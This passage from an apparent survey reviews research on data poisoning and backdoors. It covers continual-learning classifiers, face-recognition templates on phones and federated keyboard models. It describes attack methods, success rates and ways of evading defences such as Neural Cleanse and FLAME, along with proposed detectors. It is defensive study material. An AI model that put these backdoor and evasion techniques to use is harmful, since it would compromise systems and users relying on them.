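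The attacker normally poisoned 10% of the images in one round. The researchers tried three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a faint overlay and a subtle warping of the image. A backdoor planted in the initial training worked at least 99% of the time at first. All three backdoors gradually stopped working, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. Training on clean data did not reinforce the network's response to the trigger, and each update moved the weights further from their poisoned values.

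How long a backdoor lasted depended on several things:

- Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those planted in a later update.
- More visible triggers lasted longer, so the attacker had to trade persistence against concealment.
- Larger changes in the honest data made the network forget the trigger sooner.
- A higher share of poisoned images helped at first, but beyond a certain point it made the backdoor fade faster. The researchers' theory, which covers only simpler models, had not predicted this.

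An operator can also make a backdoor fade faster by taking larger training steps. Keeping the steps large throughout lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60%. But when, within each update, the researchers quickly raised the step size to a high value and then let it decline, a single update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy stayed at 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can keep a backdoor working by continuing to supply poisoned data. A partly faded backdoor is also harder to detect, because some scanners look for a trigger that works almost every time. When Li and colleagues adjusted one such scanner, Neural Cleanse, to look for triggers that work only half the time, the average score for clean networks rose to 2.27, above the threshold of 2 that the scanner uses to flag a backdoor.

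### Backdoors built to survive

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, also found that ordinary backdoors fade, and looked for a way to make them last. Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of new tasks or data while trying to keep what it learned before. In one of their tests, a network learns to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, then two others, and so on through five tasks. Without precautions, it would largely forget the first pair by the end. Some methods prevent this by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and others mix old or artificially generated examples into the new data.

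These precautions can also protect a backdoor. When the researchers trained a network on five tasks in turn, the neurons most important for the first task hardly changed afterwards, with their weights moving by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor placed in the stable neurons kept working through all five tasks, while one placed in random neurons failed as soon as the network learned the second task.

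Guo and colleagues built two attacks based on this idea. In the "blind" version, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss, for example in a public repository from which the victim copies it. The code adds triggers and false labels to some of the training images. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the data or the training run. The same code runs during every later task and is designed to keep the earlier backdoor intact, so the backdoor does not have to survive training without tampering.

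In the "latent" version, the attacker controls the training of one task and nothing afterwards, as someone who publishes a pretrained network for others to build on would. Since the attacker cannot observe which neurons will stay stable, the method estimates which ones matter most for the current task and plants the backdoor there. Later tasks use clean data and clean code. An attacker who can only submit images cannot carry out either version.

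Across six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image datasets, the latent backdoor worked 82% to 95% of the time and the blind one 85% to 99%. When the researchers planted latent backdoors at different points in a sequence of tasks, the success rate fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. The attack also worked on a language model that learned to sort newsgroup posts. The trigger, the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford, made the model file hockey posts under baseball. The success rate averaged 93% over ten tasks and was still 85% after the last one. The attack usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images, typically by around four or five points, but a victim without a clean copy of the network would have nothing to compare it with.

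The researchers tested the latent attack against two defences. SentiNet looks for a small region of an image that determines the network's answer regardless of the rest. I-BAU searches for small changes to an image that could activate a backdoor, and retrains the network to ignore them. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade each defence, its success rate fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. They ran this test on only one network and one continual-learning method, and did not try the varying step sizes that worked for Li and colleagues. Larger steps might disturb the stable neurons, but would presumably also make the network forget its earlier tasks.

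An attacker who supplies only images can also sometimes plant a lasting backdoor. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025), in *Attack on Prompt*, studied systems that keep a large pretrained vision network frozen and train only a final classification layer and small sets of extra inputs, called prompts. The attacker supplies the images for one class and adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of them, leaving the labels correct. To find a pattern that lasts, the attacker trains a substitute system on other images and keeps adjusting the pattern while the substitute learns new tasks. The frozen weights probably help the attacker, because later training is less likely to erase the backdoor. The pattern had almost no effect on systems that had not trained on the poisoned images, so its effect came from a backdoor learned in training and not from a general ability to disrupt image classifiers.

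| Attack | What the attacker controls | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Three older backdoors, tested by Guo and colleagues | Poisoned images in the first of five tasks | 73% to 75% on average, with a sharp fall in later tasks |
| Blind attack | The loss code in every task | 85% to 99% |
| Latent attack | The training of one task | 82% to 95% |
| Attack by Nguyen and colleagues | At most 25 correctly labelled images | 94% to almost 100% over 5 to 20 tasks, except 71% for one system after 20 |

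The exception was a system that uses all its prompts for every image instead of picking the most relevant ones, so clean prompts always had some influence on the answer.

### One poisoned task

An attacker who knows very little can still do lasting damage without a trigger. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees only the current task's data and has no access to the network. The attacker only degrades images with standard effects such as blur, leaving the labels correct.

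BAIT, the variant that does more harm to later learning, degrades the images of only half the classes in a task. The network can then use blur to tell some classes apart, so it learns less about what the objects look like. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, BAIT in the third task reduced the final accuracy over all classes from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy fell by 18.5 points on the classes learned before the attack and by 13.7 points on those learned afterwards. In a network trained on all the classes at once, the same poisoned images did almost no harm to the other classes.

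These figures are for Learning without Forgetting. With elastic weight consolidation, another common method, the overall loss was only 3.4 points, though that network scored just 18.2% without any attack. The attacker also has to degrade nearly every image in the chosen classes, because degrading 80% of them was much less effective. The attack is much weaker if the operator mixes some old images into later training, which the systems in this study do not do.

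Measuring accuracy on held-out images does not reliably reveal the attack, because those images come from the same delivery as the training images and are blurred too. Kaspersky's test of its spam filter had the same problem.

As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and measuring how much the task changes the network's internal responses. If the change is larger than for an early task that the operator trusts, the operator restores the checkpoint and skips the new data. In a test where 8% of the tasks were poisoned, this method caught 80% of the attacks that degraded every class and 60% of the BAIT attacks. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 92%. At these rates, out of 100 tasks, the operator would discard about six clean ones to catch about six of the eight attacks that degraded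 every class, or about eleven clean ones to catch about five of the eight BAIT attacks.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also proposes a check from one task to the next for attacks that are rare but unlimited in size. For frequent attacks of limited size, it derives how strongly training should resist changes to the weights.

### A guarantee against an attacker who reacts

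A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. A certificate is a proven limit on the damage from any attack that meets certain conditions. Earlier certificates assumed that the attacker poisons a fixed dataset before training starts. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive one for an attacker who watches every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. It gives an upper bound on the long-run average loss, provided that each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker and that the attacker must choose from a limited set of examples.

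The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights. Suppose that, wherever the weights are and whatever the attacker sends,

current loss + expected change in λ ≤ c

Over many steps, the rises and falls in λ largely cancel out, so the average loss cannot exceed c.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose honest examples always equal 0, and each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the newest example. The attacker supplies 5% of the examples, each with any value from −1 to 1. The loss is the weight's distance from 0, and λ is ten times that distance. Each step removes a tenth of the distance, and the attacker adds back at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on average. The average change in λ is therefore at most 0.05 minus the current distance. Adding the loss cancels the current distance and gives a bound of c = 0.05. However the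 attacker reacts, the average distance from 0 cannot exceed 0.05 in the long run.

Finding a useful λ is much harder for realistic models. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating an average in 20 dimensions and for linear classifiers that separate two classes of images, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also applied their method to a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer. In the image tests, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certified limit. They leave deep networks, including all the larger ones discussed in this section, to future work.

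Even for a linear classifier, the guarantee bounds only the long-run average, so performance could still collapse briefly. The image certificates bound the loss on ordinary images, so a backdoor with a rare trigger could stay well within the limit.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

All of these were laboratory experiments, mostly on small public datasets. Their data streams are orderly, with labeled images and, in the continual-learning tests, a clear beginning and end to each task. A deployed classifier may receive a mixture of old and new material from thousands of people. Its operator may also retrain it from scratch, which would remove a backdoor hidden in the old weights but not one in the stored data.

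The attacks also differ in what they require. To prepare a sudden collapse, an attacker has to influence many batches in a row and know the current weights. The blind and latent attacks require a victim who uses someone else's code or pretrained network, as many developers do. For spam filters, Google's Elie Bursztein recommends limiting how much each contributor can supply. A similar limit for image classifiers would make it harder to poison a whole task, but it would probably not stop an attacker who needs only 25 images. So far, the 25-image attack has been shown only on systems that learn prompts for a frozen network.

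## Face recognition on phones that updates its stored template

On some phones that unlock by face recognition, each unlock can update the template, a small set of stored numbers that describes the owner's face. These phones keep learning from new pictures even though the neural network that analyses the pictures stays fixed. An attacker who gets the phone to update the template with the right pictures can make it accept a second person.

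### Enrolment, matching and ageing

At enrolment, the network converts one or more pictures of the owner's face into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. FaceNet, a network common in research, produces 512 numbers per picture. These numbers act as coordinates, and the network is trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. The phone stores the owner's embeddings as the template. At each unlock, it computes a new embedding and accepts the face if the distance from the template is below a threshold.

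A looser threshold rejects the owner less often but lets in more strangers. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) set the threshold of a FaceNet matcher where both errors occurred at the same rate, 0.9% (the equal error rate).

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so a template from enrolment day matches the owner less and less well. Loosening the match threshold would make the phone easier for the owner to unlock, but also easier for anyone else. Adding recent pictures to the template helps the owner without loosening the threshold. Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, propose such a method for roadside cameras, which often capture faces from the side. With four stored samples per person instead of one, the share of faces identified correctly at a 45-degree angle rose from 71.2% to 94.5%, though they simulated the angles by altering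 embeddings.

### Apple's update rule

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two situations in which Face ID adds to its stored data. After a successful match, it may use the new embedding for a finite number of further matches if the quality is good enough. After a failed match that came close, it adds a new capture if the user immediately enters the passcode. This lets the phone keep up with larger changes, such as a shaved beard. Face ID discards the added capture after a finite number of matches, or if the user stops matching it. The document gives neither the number of matches nor the threshold for a close failure.

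Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before any update to the stored face template, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. Pocket-lint reported that Google's Pixel 4 began automatically using some unlock images to improve its face model after the phone's release.

Apple's passcode rule has already caused a phone to accept the wrong person. In MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), a man unlocks his brother's iPhone X with his own face. The brothers later explained that Face ID had rejected him at first, but began to accept him after they entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* notes that Apple designed Face ID to do this. However, a correct passcode doesn't show that the face in front of the camera is the owner's.

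### Moving the template towards an attacker

An attacker who doesn't look like the phone's owner has to submit intermediate faces that gradually shift the stored template toward the attacker's own. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) gave what they believed to be the first demonstration of such an attack. Their system stored the average of ten webcam pictures for each of 40 people. They simulated an attacker submitting specially computed faces, which a real attacker could print on paper and hold up to the camera. After five of these, the system accepted a randomly chosen attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, and still accepted the victims about as often as before. After ten, the attacker's rate approached 50% for most victims, but many victims were having trouble getting in.

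The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the system, including the victim's template. The system was also poor by current standards, since it rejected several owners more than half the time even without an attack. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to other matchers, to several templates per person and to attackers who know less.

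An attacker can get in without shutting the owner out. Suppose faces are points on a line, with the owner's enrolled face at 0 and the attacker's at 1.4, and the phone accepts anything within 1 of the template. These proportions are roughly those of FaceNet, where the threshold was 0.96 and unrelated faces tend to lie about 1.4 apart. The phone rejects the attacker's bare face. With a disguise, the attacker appears at 0.9, and the phone accepts and stores this face. A phone that compares each new face with the closest stored sample will then accept the attacker's bare face, which is only 0.5 from the stored disguise. The owner's samples are still at 0, so the owner gets in as usual.

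A phone that compares new faces with the average of its samples is harder to fool. If it holds ten samples at 0, adding one at 0.9 moves the average to only 0.08. The learned centre drifts in the same way as in the anomaly detectors discussed earlier. To be accepted without a disguise, the attacker must move the average to 0.4, which takes six samples if each lies 0.9 beyond the current average. An average of 0.4 is within 1 of both faces, so the phone accepts both. If the faces were more than 2 apart, no average could be close enough to both, and the attack would lock the owner out.

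### Success rates across networks

Lovisotto and colleagues wanted an attack that the phone's owner would not notice. Owners who have trouble unlocking their phones are likely to enrol again, which would end the attack. The attacker has physical access to the phone's camera but cannot tamper with the device or feed it digital images. The attacker also has one photo of the victim but does not know the stored template. In the main experiment, the attacker does know the recognition network, the type of matcher and its threshold, and can practise on other people's pictures to estimate which disguises the phone will accept.

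The disguise is a pair of glasses with a computed colour pattern on the frame, which the attacker remakes for each step. The researchers added the glasses digitally to photos of 200 people who served as attackers, so nobody wore a physical pair. They tested 1,000 random pairs of attacker and victim, and each template started with ten pictures. The attack counted as a success once the matcher accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without the glasses.

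| Network | Compared with the average of stored samples: success after 1, 3 and 10 attempts | Compared with the closest stored sample: success after 1, 3 and 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1%, 9%, 77% | 40%, 93%, 95% |
| VGG16 | 4%, 19%, 85% | 61%, 98%, 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2%, 20%, 97% | 38%, 95%, 96% |

The attempts include failed ones, which were fairly rare because the matcher accepted around four in five of the disguises the attacker expected to work. Giving recent samples more weight made the attack faster. With FaceNet and the average, for example, this raised the success rate after three attempts from 9% to 55%. How often the matcher rejected the owner hardly changed.

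An attacker who did not know the network did much worse. When the researchers designed the glasses on one network and tried them on another, 5% to 30% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts, depending on the networks and the matcher. Most of the others failed because the target system never accepted a disguise. These attackers still had some help, because they could practise on the target system with other people's templates.

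Every accepted disguise also unlocks the phone, so the attacker gets in with the first one. Poisoning the template adds only the ability to unlock the phone later without a disguise. This is of little use to a thief, who needs to get in only once, but it could matter a good deal to a colleague or partner who can pick up the phone every day.

### Detecting a poisoned template

One long-standing precaution is to require a closer match to update the template than to unlock the phone. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) describes a threshold so strict that it should keep all impostors' samples out of the template. When Biggio and colleagues used such a threshold in 2012, their system never updated most people's templates in ordinary use. The attack still worked, because the attacker placed each sample just inside the stricter limit. Lovisotto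 and colleagues found that current systems generally use the same threshold for updating and unlocking.

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard for anomaly detectors, which pauses updates when false alarms rise, does not work well for face recognition on phones. The owner of a poisoned phone sees almost no extra rejections, and the phone has no separate set of the owner's pictures to test on.

Lovisotto and colleagues instead detect attacks from the direction of each update. An attacker has to keep moving the template towards one face, while the owner's own pictures shift it in more varied directions. Their detector takes the direction from each new sample to the template's average and measures the angle between the directions for consecutive updates. If the angle is too small, it removes the samples. They compared attacks with more than 1.1 million legitimate updates in which the owner had aged, grown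 a beard, turned sideways or put on glasses. The equal error rate was 7.7% for FaceNet, 7.9% for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for VGG16. Glasses were the hardest case, at 11% to 15%, because sunglasses in particular shift every picture of a person in much the same direction.

At these settings, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the matcher still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos. It would also discard about one in thirteen legitimate updates on FaceNet. That seems tolerable, since the owner loses some adaptation but is not locked out.

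These results are for a matcher that uses the average. With a matcher that uses the closest stored sample, 38% to 61% of attacks succeed after one attempt, before the detector has two updates to compare. The poisoned samples in the test arrived one after another. In practice, an owner may unlock a phone dozens of times between two visits by the attacker, so a detector that compares only consecutive updates would rarely compare two poisoned ones.

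Typing patterns also change over time. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, found that the typing speed of two thirds of users changed significantly over 110 days. They let a small adapter follow the change but penalise it for moving away from a fixed anchor. A limit of this kind restricts the total distance the adapter can move, so splitting an attack into small steps does not get around it, but it also restricts how much of the owner's own change the adapter can follow. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) recommends scheduled re-enrolment to manage ageing. This takes the user some effort but would also remove anything an attacker had added.

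Huang and Xiang's method also keeps a fixed reference, the enrolment picture, which it never deletes. This may help an attacker, because the phone still recognises the owner and nothing seems wrong. The method compares each face with the closest stored sample, and Lovisotto and colleagues found this kind of matcher the easiest to poison. It stores only samples that differ clearly from the existing ones, as an attacker's would. It deletes the oldest additions once there are 30, but Huang and Xiang report that a person's collection usually stops growing after five to ten matches, so a planted sample could remain for a long time. They did not test any attacks.

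### What a real phone would change

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated the full attack on a current phone. *Biometric Backdoors* assumes that the system never discards a stored sample and presents this behavior as similar to Face ID's, but according to Apple's documentation, the data that Face ID adds expire. A planted face would presumably disappear from an iPhone unless the attacker kept using it, and each successful use might renew it. The documentation doesn't give the numbers that determine how long it would last.

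Lovisotto and colleagues worked with ordinary colour photos, whereas Face ID combines an infrared image with a depth map, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. A colour pattern on a pair of glasses may have little effect on either, so an attacker might need a different disguise.

Face ID also has a separate network for spotting photos and masks. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, distinguishes checking whether a sample comes from a live person from matching, which checks whose face it is. A liveness check would probably stop a face printed on paper, but it has much less to detect when the attacker is a live person wearing glasses.

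Liveness checks can also fail. The Vietnamese security company Bkav (2017) unlocked an iPhone X with a mask that cost about $150 and took nine to ten hours to get right. A second mask, which cost about $200, worked immediately after the owner had enrolled. Bkav made its own phones, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its experimenters never entered the passcode while making the first mask, so that Face ID could not learn the mask from a near match that failed. Because the tests were designed to fool the phone without any learning, they provide little evidence about poisoning.

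The iPhone requires the passcode after five failed matches, according to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*. This limit would seriously hinder an attacker who does not know the network and has to guess, but it would rarely stop one whose disguises work four times out of five.

Someone who knows the passcode can already open the phone, but if their face resembles the owner's closely enough, they could also use the close-failure rule to add it to the stored template. They might then keep access for a time after the owner changes the passcode. A family resemblance can also be enough to unlock the phone without any update to the template. MacRumors (2017) reported that a ten-year-old unlocked his mother's new iPhone X on his first try, just after she had set it up. The phone stopped accepting him when she registered her face again.

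### A change that exists on one phone

Apple puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone else's iPhone with Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000. That figure does not apply to a phone that has learned a second face. Apple can test its network and update rule on volunteers, but it cannot test the template on a customer's phone, because Face ID data never leave the device. Apps cannot check the template either, because they receive only the result of the authentication attempt, according to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025).

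Keeping the template secret protects the owner, since a stolen template could reveal facial features that the owner can't replace. But it also means a poisoned template can go unnoticed on a phone whose software is genuine and up to date. The owner can check for one by asking someone else to try to unlock the phone, but that only works if the owner already suspects the right person.

The attack is much easier to undo than to detect. Resetting Face ID deletes the enrolled data and everything the phone has added to it, so the owner can enrol again without an old checkpoint or a record of which update was malicious. An attacker also has to start over in person with each phone.

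## Keyboard models trained jointly on many phones

In federated learning, a poisoned update can affect every phone that uses the shared model, whereas a poisoned face template affects only one phone. Google's Gboard keyboard had over 1 billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Google trained Gboard's next-word predictor on the federated platform described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). The method suits keyboards because users supply the labels as they type. After "see you", for example, the label is the next word the user types.

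### One round of training

1. The server picks some phones at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing.
3. Each phone subtracts the model it received from the model it now has, and sends back the difference.
4. The server averages the differences and adds the average to the shared model.

If G is the shared model, m the number of phones in the round and Lᵢ the model on phone i after local training, then

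G(new) = G + (1/m) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Suppose 100 phones take part and training has nearly finished, so honest updates are small. For one weight, the 99 honest updates add up to 0.99. An attacker controls the remaining phone and wants to raise that weight by 1.

| What the attacker's phone sends | Change in the shared weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.99 + 1) / 100 = 0.02 |
| 100 | (0.99 + 100) / 100 = 1.01 |
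| 100, which the server clips to 0.5 | (0.99 + 0.5) / 100 = 0.015 |

The attacker can do the same to every weight at once by training a backdoored copy X of the shared model G and sending 100 × (X − G). The honest updates almost cancel out, so the new shared model is nearly X. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues named this attack "model replacement" in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018).

The server can limit the damage by clipping updates, as in the experiments on image classifiers. The size of an update with millions of weights is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the norm exceeds a limit S, the server shrinks the whole update until its norm equals S. In the example, the clipped attacker adds only 0.005 per round and would need 200 rounds to raise the weight by 1, even if the honest phones' updates never lowered it. With 20 of the 100 phones, the attacker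 would need only ten rounds. Once a server clips updates, the attacker's success depends mainly on how many phones the attacker controls.

### Secure aggregation hides honest and malicious updates alike

The update a phone sends can reveal what its user typed. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) recovered typed words with high accuracy from updates to Gboard's next-word model, and could often reconstruct whole sentences. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

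Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual update. In a simple version, two phones have updates of 0.3 and −0.1 and share a secret random number, 7.2. One phone adds the number and sends 7.5, and the other subtracts it and sends −7.3. The server learns little from either message alone, but the messages add up to 0.2, the sum of the original updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that Gboard uses secure aggregation together with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user can affect the model and adds noise.

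The protocol also protects the attacker. In the example with 100 phones, the server would receive a total of 100.99. The operator might notice that this was unusually large, but could not tell which phone was responsible. The server also cannot clip individual updates, because it cannot see them. Unless the protocol makes each phone prove the size of its update, the software on the phone has to do the clipping, and an attacker who controls the phone can change that software. In its white paper, Google expects trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, to play a larger role. These could in principle check individual updates without showing them to the operator.

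### The first backdoor experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a keyboard using posts from about 83,000 Reddit users. Each user stood in for a phone, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen word after a certain phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Users triggered the backdoor themselves by typing the phrase.

A single malicious update made the backdoor work almost 100% of the time without making the model worse at predicting other words. The success rate then declined, but even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared because honest updates were still large, while those planted near the end lasted much longer.

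An attacker cannot choose when the server picks a particular phone. In a test over 100 rounds, controlling 8 of 80,000 participants (0.01%) was enough for an average success rate of 50%. With that share, the server would pick one of the attacker's phones about once in 100 rounds. Poisoning only the data on the phones required far more phones, but the paper gives inconsistent figures of 400 participants and 2.5%, which would be 2,000.

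The server in these tests did not clip updates. In a separate test with 1,000 participants per round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined clipping with random noise. The attack still worked for some phrases if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the participants. Stricter limits stopped it but also made the keyboard much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They found that clipping and a little noise weakened backdoors on handwritten characters without reducing overall accuracy. The type of data may explain much of the disagreement. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the two measures cut a backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16% on handwritten characters. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors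 working 60% to 70% of the time. The two experiments used different clipping limits, so the comparison is rough, but good results on handwriting are weak evidence that a keyboard model is safe.

### Backdoors that survive personalisation

People write differently, so some systems also have each phone adapt the shared model to its owner. The phone may fine-tune the whole model, or keep some layers private and share only the rest. This adaptation tends to erase a backdoor, as benign updates do in image classifiers.

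Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested ten personalisation methods in *Lurking in the shadows*. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, a model replacement attack succeeded 10.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on each phone. This was close to the 10.4% rate at which the network gave the attacker's chosen answer without any attack. But on a dataset of network traffic, a simple attack that did not scale up its updates still succeeded 92.7% of the time after fine-tuning.

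The PFedBA attack adjusts its trigger to suit the model. It relies on the same kind of dot product as the sudden-collapse attack on image classifiers, here between g, the gradient on ordinary data, and b, the gradient on data with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. If g = (3, 1) and b = (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, and a fine-tuning step on ordinary data raises the backdoor's loss, which starts to erase the backdoor from the phone's model. If b = (2, 1) instead, the dot product is 7, and the same step strengthens the backdoor. PFedBA searches for a trigger that brings b as close as possible to g, so that ordinary fine-tuning no longer erases the backdoor. This also makes the malicious updates look more like ordinary ones, so they are harder for the server to filter out.

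The researchers simulated 100 devices, 10 of which belonged to the attacker. The server picked 10 of the 100 at random in each round. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and N-BaIoT (traffic from nine internet-connected devices). With no defence other than personalisation, PFedBA worked between 82.7% and 100% of the time across all four datasets and ten methods. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed.

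They then added four defences on the server. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to one another, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight. DnC removes the updates that stand out most along the main direction in which updates differ. FLAME groups similar updates, discards suspicious ones, clips the rest and adds noise. The table shows success rates on Fashion-MNIST after ordinary fine-tuning. CerP is an earlier attack that can also adjust its trigger, but only slightly.

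| Attack | No server defence | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | DnC | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Model replacement | 10.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| CerP | 62.9% | 10.6% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 9.4% |
| PFedBA | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Across all ten personalisation methods, PFedBA's success rate on this dataset ranged from 73.8% to 99.9% against these defences. Lyu and colleagues report that it also got past two defences that run on the phones, Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, and succeeded more than 70% of the time against three further defences.

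PFedBA has not been shown to work on a keyboard, since none of its four test datasets contains text. The trigger on Fashion-MNIST is a 10-by-10-pixel square in the middle of a 28-by-28-pixel image. An attacker can adjust pixels gradually but has to build a typed trigger out of whole words, and the backdoor would affect ordinary users only if they typed those words. The attacker in these tests also controlled a tenth of all devices.

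*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2025 paper, takes the opposite approach and makes the backdoor task as distinct as possible from the main one. It also notes that many earlier attacks require the attacker to control a large share of the participants or scale up the updates.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case that the danger is exaggerated, in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Two of the four authors worked at Google. The paper points out that leading attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. It gives 0.01% as a realistic upper limit for an attacker who alters updates, because this requires breaking into each phone's software, and 0.1% for one who only poisons the data on the phones.

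Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's estimate of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and might need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who had broken into so many phones could use them for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

The researchers tested attacks that try to make a model worse for everyone. With plain averaging, malicious updates from 0.01% of participants reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of shopping records. Poisoned data from 0.1% of participants reduced accuracy on these datasets by only 1.5 and 0.1 points, respectively. The paper gives conflicting figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters. A loss of nine points would matter to a keyboard's users, but clipping nearly eliminated the damage. Even when 1% of participants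 were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

Plain averaging did as well as it did partly because the server picked so few phones. In the handwriting test, it picked 50 out of 34,000 per round, so with 0.01% of them malicious, only about one round in 200 would include a malicious phone. But the paper notes that real systems may use up to 5,000 phones per round. With the same share of malicious phones, about two in five of those rounds would include at least one. A large system therefore needs clipping, because it can't rely on chance to keep malicious phones out.

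Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelled data can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences. They consider 0.01% a realistic share of malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues achieved a 50% success rate with that share, but against a server without clipping. With clipping and noise, the attacker needed 50 of the 1,000 phones in a round. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a random draw of 1,000 will usually contain none and practically never contain 50. The 0.01% estimate therefore makes this particular attack implausible too, provided that the system can enforce clipping on phones the attacker controls.

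Some researchers reply that an attacker can create fake phones instead of breaking into real ones. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that taking over a large share of real phones is unaffordable and proposes an attack that needs only fake participants and the shared models the server sends them. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), by Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (also an author of the sceptical paper), compares the costs. It assumes that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that one such device in 100 has the right app with real user data. Controlling 100 real participants would then cost $10,000, while 112 fake ones would cost $112.

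In Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 honest participants and clipping, fake participants reduced accuracy to 52.5%. An attacker who also took over three real participants, and used their data to generate realistic images for the fake ones, reduced it to 46.2% for $300. The $10,000 attack reduced it to 41.7%. These prices depend on the size of the system. To make up 10% of the users of a keyboard with a billion real users, an attacker would need about 111 million fakes. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri are protected against large-scale use of fake participants, and see more danger for apps built on third-party code. They did not test backdoors either.

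Newer tests have mostly supported the sceptics on how attacks should be measured. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to studies in which a fixed number of malicious phones takes part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 phones at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked. The researchers re-ran known attacks with random selection, uneven data, slow phones and unreliable connections. Several attacks became unstable or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. Scaling up updates was especially conspicuous, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that it caused no loss of accuracy.

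Their attacker still controls 1% to 10% of participants, at least a hundred times the sceptics' limit for malicious updates. They also found that practice lags behind research on defence. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list, only three include defences designed to resist poisoning, and more than half of the industrial ones lack secure aggregation. An operator without secure aggregation can inspect individual updates, but its users have less privacy.

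Some new attacks still rely on many malicious phones. *XFED* (2026) describes one that does not require them to coordinate. In a simulation with 10,000 participants and a defence called SignGuard, the attack's impact score was 22 when 5% of participants were malicious (the equivalent of 50 million phones on Gboard). At 20%, the score was 73 and the model was nearly unusable.

### Larger language models

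Federated learning also works for the larger language models behind chat assistants, but sending all their weights back and forth would be slow, so participants usually train and exchange only LoRA adapters. There is still little research on attacks in this setting. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence paper from October, calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

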